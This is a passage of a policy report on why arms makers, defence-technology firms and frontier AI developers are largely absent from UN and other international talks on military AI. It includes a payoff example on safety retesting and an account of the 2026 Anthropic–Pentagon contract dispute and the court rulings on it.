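Some of them were franker than Microsoft had been in its written submission. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, said of AI systems that "we see these systems fail all the time", and that making them go wrong was easier than people thought. He said companies had plenty of principles on fairness, security and robustness but no agreed way to apply them, and that nobody had settled what robustness means for a given system. Sully, who had previously worked for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, also said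 states would struggle to police an agreement because an AI-guided weapon leaves no forensic signature like that of a nuclear explosion. Advai sells testing of AI systems, so it gains if governments worry about their reliability, but his point about verification holds regardless.

Arnaud Valli of Comand AI warned that developers of technology with both civilian and military uses could lose touch with conditions on the battlefield. He also acknowledged that his company had to make a profit and that reliability was sometimes very hard to achieve. Such remarks give diplomats a supplier's own account of its difficulties, which they seldom get from official statements.

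The conference closed two weeks before the deadline for written views. UN News quoted speakers from four organisations, of which only Microsoft had a submission in the Secretary-General's report. For a small company, sending a speaker to Geneva for two days may have been easier than drafting a formal position on international security.

The conference did not aim for an agreement among governments and did not produce one. In *Benchmark I*, the first of three planned reports on the conference, Afina and Mannsperger describe what participants agreed on and what they left unresolved. They report that the Dutch presentation raised the problem of defence ministries' dependence on privately owned infrastructure. A ministry and its suppliers could usefully have discussed this problem face to face.

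UNIDIR scheduled the second conference for 18–19 June 2026, directly after the informal exchange, so that a company could attend both on one trip. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* lists industry experts among the intended participants. In October, UNIDIR's director Robin Geiss announced consultations with defence-technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, according to ABC News, but named no firms. Investors had not featured much in the earlier meetings, but they could matter a good deal because young defence companies depend on their money.

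### SIPRI's closed dialogue

On 9–10 September 2026 SIPRI brought officials and companies together in Stockholm for a closed dialogue on the lawful development and use of military AI. SIPRI (2026) lists participants from defence and foreign ministries, universities, industry, the Red Cross, NATO and UNIDIR. It does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of the firms absent from other talks attended.

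The subject was narrower than at UNIDIR's events. Participants compared how states and companies deal with each other while designing and buying a system, and how much they discuss international humanitarian law in the process. A supplier can still change the data or the threshold at modest cost during design, but a lawyer who first sees the finished product may have to choose between approving it and sending it back.

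SIPRI has so far published a short notice of the meeting. The wider project will produce recommendations for states on turning their legal commitments into norms, standards and guidance for industry. Governments would then decide whether to adopt the recommendations, so the companies would remain advisers.

### Which companies are missing

The table sorts companies by the types of supplier described earlier. The middle column draws on the Secretary-General's report, the June 2026 agenda, the roundtable's membership list, UN News' article on the 2025 conference and UNIDIR's accounts of its work with industry. The right-hand column lists prominent suppliers that these documents do not show as participants. It does not reflect who attended the CCW sessions or spoke at REAIM.

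| Type of company | Taking part by name | Prominent firms not named |
|---|---|---|
| Long-established arms maker | HAVELSAN (mainly software) | Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Norinco |
| Defence-technology company | Cassi AI, Comand AI, ideaForge | Anduril, Palantir, Helsing |
| Cloud or chip provider | Microsoft | Amazon Web Services, Nvidia |
| Frontier developer | none | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
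| Other technology company | Advai, Fujitsu, Hitachi America, Mozilla | |

Some companies have therefore taken part, including small and mid-sized defence-technology companies. The best-known defence-technology companies barely appear in these documents. The same is true of the largest arms makers, which attract less comment in debates about AI. None of the three frontier developers appears at all. Some companies may have joined closed meetings or asked UNIDIR to leave their names off its lists, so the documents show a lack of public participation but cannot rule out private contact.

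Microsoft often has to speak for the other companies. It is the only company in the Secretary-General's report, and Karimian is the only company representative named in all three of the roundtable's list, the report on the 2025 conference and the June 2026 agenda. Karimian and Microsoft's other roundtable member, Kaja Ciglic, both work in digital diplomacy. They are well placed to explain the company's policies, but a question about how a product behaves after an update may need an engineer to answer it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud but cannot answer for how OpenAI trained them, and it has no special knowledge of how Anduril tests a drone.

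Regular attendance may not have given Microsoft much influence either. *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance*, a study of the company's cooperation with the Israeli government, finds that Microsoft has become more prominent in debates on responsible AI but that its power to set norms appears limited where security stakes are high. Other companies could see that as a reason not to attend.

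No Chinese or Russian company appears in these documents, and nobody from either country has publicly taken part as a supplier. Their governments' perspectives are not missing, because researchers from both countries sit on the roundtable and were due to speak in June 2026.

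## Why companies are often absent

Different kinds of company, such as drone start-ups and state-owned arms groups, are probably absent for different reasons. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* criticises existing AI governance frameworks for assuming a unified "private sector" that does not exist in practice. Some causes are also easier to document than others. Most forums publish their rules on who may attend, but outsiders have to infer companies' motives from their commercial position and the record of who has attended.

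### Access to the forums

Companies have no clear right to attend the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, meetings under the treaty are open to its parties and signatories, while other states and "relevant international and non-governmental organizations" may take part as observers. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) lists the observers as organisations with UN observer status, UN agencies, other intergovernmental bodies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. The United Nations rules for a conference on one of the treaty's protocols have the same categories. A company does not fit any of them well, so it would probably have to come with a national delegation or through a trade association that the parties accepted as a non-governmental organisation.

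Outside organisations can put their views on record, but no company submitted a working paper for the expert group's 2026 sessions. UNODA lists five papers, from Egypt, Türkiye, the chair, the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association. No company is listed as an organiser of that year's side events either, although SIPRI held one on procurement and Stop Killer Robots held one with investors.

Even organisations that clearly qualify as observers depend on the goodwill of every party, because the parties confirm the rules of procedure by consensus. In November 2023 Russia objected to observers speaking in formal session. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that a year later Russia agreed to confirm the rules only if "non-governmental entities" spoke just once each, informally, after states had finished discussing every substantive item.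 They could still sit in on official plenary meetings and submit papers. At least eleven delegations, including the United States, rejected this. Austria pointed out that the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations had been instrumental in creating the treaty. Russia did not give way, so the parties lost almost the whole first day of a three-day meeting and held the rest informally.

Russia's complaint that observers had politicised earlier meetings was mainly about campaign groups, but its conditions would have covered any company that came as an observer. Under those conditions, an engineer could not have answered a delegate's question about error rates while states were still debating the issue. Observers also miss some of the discussion of the draft text. Human Rights Watch complained in 2024 that the chair had held separate informal consultations for parties and for observers. In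 January 2026 he held another online session for observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations*. Global Partners Digital (2020) documented similar trouble for outside groups in UN cyber talks.

States can write rules that allow more participation. The rules for the first conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, let "associations representing industry" attend as observers, speak in plenary meetings and submit written views. Companies can then be represented collectively without each needing a seat.

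Lack of access explains much less of companies' absence from the newer forums. According to UNODA, the General Assembly opened the June 2026 exchange to the "full participation" of industry, and the Secretary-General had invited companies to submit written views the year before. Afina writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that the REAIM organisers also sought out industry representatives for their five regional consultations in 2025. Most large suppliers could have contributed to at least some of these processes, but they do not appear in the public record. States insist that governance decisions are theirs alone, which may still discourage companies because they can advise but not vote.

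### What companies gain and lose by attending

A supplier of military AI often depends on one defence ministry. Diplomats at a disarmament meeting do not place orders, and they may agree limits on what the company sells. Business at home is also very good, and executives at fast-growing companies have more profitable work to do than attend a week of talks in Geneva. According to Al-Monitor, the hundred largest arms makers increased their sales by 7.7 per cent in 2025, with Anduril and Palantir growing fastest.

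Competition makes it harder still for a company to volunteer for limits. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, compete for orders worth $100 million in profit, and each must decide whether to retest its software fully before every update. All the numbers are invented:

- If both make the same choice, they split the orders and earn $50 million each. If only one retests, its rival delivers sooner and takes $80 million, leaving it $20 million.
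- Retesting costs a company $10 million.
- Each company that skips retesting makes accidents more likely. The expected public backlash costs A and B $10 million each, whichever of them was careless.

The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars, first with no rule and then with a rule that fines a company $40 million for skipping the retests.

| A's choice | B's choice | No rule: A / B | With the fine: A / B |
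|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | Retest | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Retest | Skip | 0 / 70 | 0 / 30 |
| Skip | Retest | 70 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Skip | Skip | 30 / 30 | −10 / −10 |

Without a rule, A earns more by skipping the retest, whatever B does. It earns 70 instead of 40 if B retests, and 30 instead of nothing if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 30 each, although both would have earned 40 by retesting. With the fine, A does better by retesting, whatever B does. If B retests, A earns 40 by retesting and 30 by skipping. If B skips, A breaks even by retesting and loses 10 by skipping. Any fine above $30 million would have the same effect. A ministry could get a similar result by buying only from suppliers that retest.

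Both companies would therefore gain $10 million from a common rule, but they might still not go to the talks to ask for one. If sending policy staff and engineers to several years of meetings costs $2 million, and a company's presence raises the chance of a rule by ten percentage points, the company would spend $2 million for an expected gain of only $1 million. It would do better to stay at home and hope that others secure the rule, since it would benefit either way.

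The example also assumes that accidents cost the suppliers a lot. If each company's carelessness cost A and B only $4 million each in backlash, they would each earn $42 million without the rule and $40 million with it. Both would then oppose the rule, even if it saved many civilian lives. The CCW decides by consensus, so they could block the rule without attending the talks, as long as one government objected for them. The Associated Press reports that the United States and Russia both want more freedom to develop AI weapons, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the states whose opposition weakened the November 2026 outcome.

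A rule also has to cover the competitor. If B were based in a country that rejected the rule, only A would risk the fine. A would still retest but earn nothing, while B would earn $70 million. A supplier may therefore sincerely favour a worldwide rule but resist one that only its own country and a few others accept.

These pressures are strongest for companies that compete for the same contracts, such as defence-technology companies and frontier developers, and weaker for a firm like Advai, which sells testing and could win business from stricter rules. The evidence that these pressures keep companies out of the talks is indirect. Klare notes that leaders of the commercial technology industry have described even mild international controls as a threat to their development of advanced models, but a company that objects to controls could just as well attend to argue against them.

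### The home government

A supplier that speaks at an international meeting may contradict its main customer. The United States voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI and did not attend the exchange that the resolution set up. If an engineer from an American contractor had told that meeting that existing tests were inadequate, states that wanted new rules could have quoted the remark against the US government. The company would have risked a valuable relationship for little gain. Other suppliers almost certainly noticed when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 in a dispute over permitted uses of its models.

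Governments can put pressure on a supplier in several ways. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state needs the expertise of private firms but damages that expertise if it controls them too tightly. A state can exert control through a contract by making continued payment depend on the company meeting its obligations. Johansen and Kruck expect governments to choose "hard regulation", with strict rules, monitoring and sanctions, where technology is changing fast and rivalry between powers is intense. They trace US policy on autonomous weapons over several decades, from cooperation with industry, through light regulation and attempts to build expertise inside government, to this harder approach. The study shows that a government can punish a supplier, but because its subject is innovation, it does not show whether the threat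 of punishment has kept any company away from the UN.

Companies outside the United States face the same problem. According to the United Nations, nine states, including France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command when it reached the full General Assembly in December 2025. A British or French arms maker that endorsed the resolution would have contradicted its own government. Neither country had opposed the broader resolution on military AI in committee, so the same company could have discussed most other military uses of AI with less risk.

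Microsoft shows that a company can take part without its government. *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance* describes the US government as one of Microsoft's most important clients and a strategic partner in defence, yet a Microsoft representative was on the agenda of the June 2026 exchange, which the US government did not attend. Microsoft's size may protect it, and its caution may too, since the views it submitted in 2025 were too general to embarrass a customer. A younger company that relies on the Pentagon for most of its income would take a bigger risk by participating.

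State-owned suppliers in China or Russia have little reason to attend separately. A company like Norinco is unlikely to take a position of its own, and its government's delegation already takes part in the talks.

### Secrecy and the law

If a delegate asks an engineer how often a targeting system mistakes civilian lorries for rocket launchers, the engineer may know the answer but be unable to give it. The ministry that bought the system may have classified the error rate because an enemy could exploit it. The test footage may be a trade secret. If a full explanation includes controlled technical data, sharing that data with a foreign diplomat can count as an export under US law and require a licence, even if both people are in the same room.

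Competition law can then limit what the company promises. A rival might propose that both firms withhold any product whose error rate exceeds a set limit. This could be a sensible safety measure, but competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between rivals about what they will sell. The legal risk is much smaller if a government sets the limit and the companies only give advice.

These obstacles affect companies differently. Classification and export controls matter most to arms makers and defence-technology companies, whose products are designed for military use. A frontier developer probably worries more about revealing to competitors how it trained its model. A company may also stay silent on a question because it does not know the answer. Microsoft has acknowledged that it has limited visibility into how customers use its technology, especially on their own infrastructure.

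Secrecy probably affects what companies say more than whether they attend. In 2025, speakers from Advai and Comand AI publicly discussed failures and poor reliability without identifying any customer's system. Secrecy may also affect whom companies send, since a policy specialist is less likely than an engineer to reveal something sensitive by accident. Some organisers already accommodate these concerns, as SIPRI did by keeping its September 2026 dialogue closed. But officials also have secrets to protect, so the closed format does not prove that companies insisted on it.

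### Small staffs and little legal expertise

Following the talks takes a lot of time. In 2026 the expert group met for ten days, the CCW review conference lasted a week, the informal exchange took three days, and the REAIM summit and UNIDIR's conference took two days each. To attend all of them, a company needed someone in Geneva or A Coruña for about 22 working days, not counting preparation or the First Committee in New York. Chairs also revise their drafts between sessions, and newcomers have to learn what the changes mean. A start-up with thirty engineers and no policy staff will probably not follow the talks.

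Many companies also lack, or at least do not advertise, expertise in international humanitarian law, which dominates the discussion. Bruun and Goussac, both SIPRI researchers, reported in 2026 that companies' websites and recruitment pages contained few references to it, citing Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Shield AI, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin as examples. Several firms that work on military AI, including Palantir, Helsing, Thales, Northrop Grumman, Skydio and Microsoft, present themselves as "responsible" or "ethical" but do not mention compliance with this law as part of this.

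This check is only suggestive, because a website shows what a company wants customers and job applicants to see. Large arms makers have big legal departments and may employ specialists they never mention publicly, so the check is better evidence of companies' priorities than of their expertise. Bruun and Goussac conclude that companies do not appear to invest in the expertise because they do not necessarily put legal compliance first, as states must. They add that demand from states might change this, although many important suppliers are small start-ups and some could not afford it.

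A shortage of staff could convincingly explain why a small drone maker is absent, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of Lockheed Martin or Google. Some small companies, including Comand AI and Cassi AI, have taken part while much larger ones have not. Companies also don't need to master the Geneva Conventions to be useful. International humanitarian law primarily binds states, and Bruun and Goussac warn governments against leaving suppliers to interpret it. An engineer can usefully explain how a change in the threshold affects false alerts, even if a government lawyer has to explain why it matters legally.

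### Distrust of suppliers

Some participants see the companies that supply armed forces as part of the problem. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* documents how large technology companies have become key military suppliers while traditional arms producers race to build more autonomous weapons. Campaigners who take this view want states to regulate the companies and may not welcome them as expert advisers.

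States can have similar reasons for suspicion. At the CCW meeting in November 2024, Palestine said it had warned that armed forces would test AI systems on populations of the Global South, and it blamed the widespread use of such systems for the large number of civilians killed in Gaza. Israel replied that people identify its targets through intelligence-based procedures and that it uses no AI system that chooses them autonomously. A delegation that believes civilians have died because of these systems will not regard the companies that make them as neutral sources of technical information.

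A treaty can build this kind of distrust into its rules. Provisional rules for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (UNODA, 2022) admit non-governmental organisations only if their purpose and activities are "consistent with the object and purpose of the Treaty". A company that makes nuclear weapons could hardly pass that test. The military AI talks have no comparable test, and one would be difficult to write while states still disagree about whether to ban, limit or merely guide the use of the technology.

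Governments have come to view industry more favourably in some respects. Afina reports that participants in the 2025 regional consultations increasingly saw structured engagement with industry as necessary for putting principles into practice. They also said that mistrust between states and industry could grow without neutral and independent channels. Others worry about regulatory capture, and SIPRI warns that states may keep formal control of decisions without making them independently.

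Distrust has so far rarely kept a company out of the newer forums. More often it makes attending unpleasant, because representatives can expect hostile questions, critical press coverage and little praise for attending. This probably matters most to large technology companies, which have consumer brands and employees who may object to military work, and less to arms makers, which are used to criticism.

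### Other routes to influence

Many of these companies may also be absent because they prefer to influence the rules elsewhere. The most direct route is through the defence ministry. Officials engage with industry during procurement, as SIPRI describes, and a company can use those meetings to argue to the people who decide that a proposed safeguard is too slow or too expensive. It can also lobby its government on the position that diplomats will take in Geneva. Standards bodies offer another route, since engineers there work out technical details, such as how to measure robustness, that a later contract or regulation may adopt.

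Microsoft uses most of these routes. According to *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance*, it takes part in standard-setting, works with academics, advises the US government and supports UNIDIR's roundtable. It has also published ideas on international AI governance, favouring flexible, principle-based arrangements among "smaller groups of like-minded states" over formal treaties. That preference gives it good reason to concentrate on friendly governments.

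If this reading is right, the companies with the best access to a powerful ministry should be missing from the talks, and those with less access should be more willing to come. The public attendance record partly fits, since it includes smaller firms such as Comand AI, Cassi AI and ideaForge but not Anduril, Palantir or Lockheed Martin. But Microsoft has excellent access in Washington and attends more than anyone else, so private influence does not always replace public participation. It is also hard to tell how well the private routes work. Klare observes that the US government's objections to international control of AI resemble those of technology leaders, but the government could have reached the same view without their influence.

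Many of the largest suppliers are probably absent by choice more than by oversight. Their absence is still harmful, because delegates from Kenya or Brazil and campaigners will not hear anything Palantir tells the Pentagon about the limits of its software. A company that lobbies in private also avoids defending its claims in front of competitors and independent researchers who could challenge them.

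### What a new channel could change

Access is the easiest obstacle to remove. States could create a separate channel with its own rules and admit companies or their associations from the start, without Russia's consent. That channel would not give companies access to the CCW, where a single party can still hold up the rules of procedure.

A channel could also save small companies time and money by letting them join remotely or share a representative, and government lawyers could brief engineers on the relevant parts of international humanitarian law. These measures would do little for a large company that has the staff but has chosen to assign them to other work.

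Secrecy is a harder obstacle to remove. Closed sessions would protect some trade secrets, and competition lawyers would worry less if states set the agenda and made the decisions. But the organisers could not declassify a customer's test results or grant an export licence. Closed sessions might also make people outside the room more distrustful. Publishing the list of participants would help, although some companies might then decline to attend.

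Discussion alone cannot change the incentives in the payoff example. A and B will retest only when skipping the retest costs them more than it earns, which requires a rule or purchase condition that covers both. Companies could help governments write one by explaining what retesting costs and which updates need it. Governments would still have to adopt and enforce it, including against the competitor that did not attend the talks.

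A new channel also cannot remove a supplier's fear of its main customer. Anonymity would offer some protection, but a ministry would probably recognise its own contractor's views in the account of a small meeting. The channel is therefore likely to attract small and medium-sized firms first, along with companies whose governments support the talks. Few of the largest American suppliers are likely to attend unless the US government wants them there, or at least makes clear that it does not mind.

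## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, one of which was autonomous weapons. The US government then told its agencies to stop using the company's technology and designated it a supply-chain risk. No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, so Anthropic and the Pentagon had to settle the limits between themselves by contract. When they failed, the courts had to decide how far the government could go in response.

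### From contract to designation

The fullest public account of the negotiations is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal trial court ruling that sets out the facts both sides accept. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it won one of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts for frontier developers. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some intelligence, but they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

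The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar language to be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael continued to exchange draft terms by email.

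Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

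On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

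OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected similar principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Although the two companies' limits sound similar, OpenAI's rest on existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond them.

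### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Court | Law behind the designation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California | A 2010 law on military procurement (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 27 August 2026: mostly for Anthropic |
| D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |

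In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but dropped that argument after the company showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and Trump's order as agencies had applied it, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

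The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its information systems as a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

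The rulings concern separate laws, so the second designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain even though the first no longer stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling.

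A win for Anthropic might not bring the business back. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. Yet distrust of Anthropic has varied within the government. The Northern District of California cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

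### The government's case

The government's main argument is about who has the authority to decide which uses are allowed. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no comparable control over a company's executives. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier should not be able to rule out a lawful use those officials want.

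There is also a practical argument against vendors setting their own limits. A system like the one that searches for rocket launchers depends on several companies. If each sets its own limits, an officer who wants to use the software in a new way must check the law, the ministry's policy and every company's terms, and in wartime there may be no time for that. AFPI contends that a vendor's power to withhold critical technology or place conditions on it can be an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but a commander would understandably object to having to call a vendor for permission.

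The Pentagon also said that it did not want to do what Anthropic was worried about. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is consistent with the Pentagon's refusal to rule out these uses in a contract if it objects to making that promise to a supplier. Officials can revise their own policy when an enemy does something unexpected, but they would need Anthropic's consent to change the contract.

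These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker ones for telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion, which covers the use of Claude in the Pentagon's own systems, including by contractors.

### The company's case

Anthropic's first argument is that it knows its product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On this view, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare resembles the speed or altitude limits an aircraft maker sets, because a customer who knows far more about combat than the manufacturer may still misjudge what the aircraft can withstand.

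On surveillance, Anthropic relied more on gaps in the law, arguing that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to use AI only lawfully gives little protection against them, because lawmakers have not yet considered them.

The company also claimed the right to refuse work it thinks wrong. It told the court that dropping these limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and several times offered to help it move to another supplier. Since Anthropic set conditions on its product but offered to help the Pentagon leave, it was not obviously dictating how the Pentagon fights.

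Anthropic argued for its limits on grounds of both reliability and conscience, which made it harder for the Pentagon to know what would satisfy the company. A limit based on reliability should end once tests show that a model is good enough, while one based on conscience may be permanent, whatever the tests show. For limits based on reliability, outsiders can ask what evidence would be sufficient.

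Its critics can also question how much the limits would have achieved. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly observe how the armed forces used the model, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. It would have relied on the Pentagon to follow the limits. This weakens any claim that the limits would have reliably prevented misuse. It also weakens Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was seeking a "veto power" over operations, since the company could not have known when to use one.

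### Where full autonomy begins

Critics of both sides argue that the line between full and near-full autonomy is too vague to enforce in a contract. The public statements support this view. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", while Parnell ruled out weapons that operate "without human involvement", and these phrases may not cover the same systems.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol an area of ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any rocket launcher it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon system under the definition used in most of the international talks. But a person chose the area, the time and the type of target, so the Pentagon could truthfully say that a human was involved. Anthropic and the Pentagon might therefore sign a contract against "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether it prohibits this drone.

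The boundary is also unclear for decision-support software. If the software proposes 60 targets in ten minutes and an officer must approve each one, the officer has ten seconds for each decision. This is formally decision support, so a limit on autonomous weapons would not cover it, even though the officer may approve nearly everything in practice. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That standard could permit either system, depending on what counts as appropriate.

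A vague term matters more when only two parties have agreed to it. A treaty body can publish interpretations and a court can build up case law, but disputes under a classified contract would mostly stay between the company and the ministry. Even perfect wording would have limited only the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the Pentagon could take the same task to another developer. Other governments' rules would not necessarily have restricted such uses either. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in Europe, excludes defence entirely.

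### What other developers permit

Frontier developers and other large AI companies publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models. The table summarises the main terms that affect military use and gives the date of each version described. Companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ.

| Company | Policy and date | Main terms on military use |
|---|---|---|
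| Anthropic | Usage policy, September 2025 | Bars designing or producing weapons; separate terms for Pentagon users |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, October 2025 | Bars developing, procuring or using weapons; national-security uses need OpenAI's approval |
| Google | Generative AI prohibited use policy, December 2024 | No specific rule on military use; bars dangerous or illegal activities |
| Meta | Llama 4 acceptable use policy, April 2025 | Bars military and warfare uses, but Meta has exempted US national-security agencies and their contractors since November 2024 |
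| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | No general rule on military use; bars critical harm to human life and the development of weapons of mass destruction |

The strictest public policies make exceptions for military customers. Anthropic's public policy bars weapons work, but its Pentagon terms permitted offensive cyber operations. Meta's bars all use in warfare but exempts the US armed forces. A diplomat who read only the public documents would therefore have a poor idea of what armed forces may do with these models. Hegseth's order of January 2026 widens the gap between public policies and permitted military uses, because Pentagon contracts must now allow any lawful use regardless of the supplier's public policy.

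Companies can also change their policies without anyone else's consent. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the revised principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. A pledge that a company can withdraw at will is a weak basis for other states' security. Anthropic kept its limits for longer under pressure, but lost the contract as a result.

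### Consequences for an international dialogue

Three of the disputed terms would benefit from a shared definition. The most obvious is autonomy. States could say whether a weapon is under enough human control if a person chooses the area and the target type but not the individual target. They could also consider how much time an officer needs for an approval to count as a decision. Participants could discuss both questions without revealing classified contracts, and company engineers could explain what operators see and can change.

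"Lawful use" is another. Many states are negotiating in Geneva because they think existing law leaves too much open, and a clause that permits all lawful uses leaves the same gaps in the contract. If the United States accepted a new binding rule on autonomous weapons, the clause would no longer permit uses that broke the rule, and suppliers would not have to negotiate the point one by one. US opposition to such a rule currently makes this unlikely.

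States and companies could also agree on what counts as a supplier's control over a system after delivery. The Pentagon and Anthropic spent months in court partly over whether the company could shut Claude down remotely, a question that engineers from both sides could probably have answered quickly. Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens is a less promising subject for talks on military AI because it mainly concerns domestic law and human rights.

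The episode probably makes American companies less willing to discuss military AI in public. Michael's memo recommending the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. A developer that told diplomats in Geneva that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons would be repeating much of what Amodei said in February. Lin ruled that the Constitution protects such statements, but Anthropic won that ruling only after nearly six months of litigation and is still excluded under the other law. The company had estimated the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

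CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology. The dispute began after the 2025 talks, so it cannot explain why frontier developers were missing from them.

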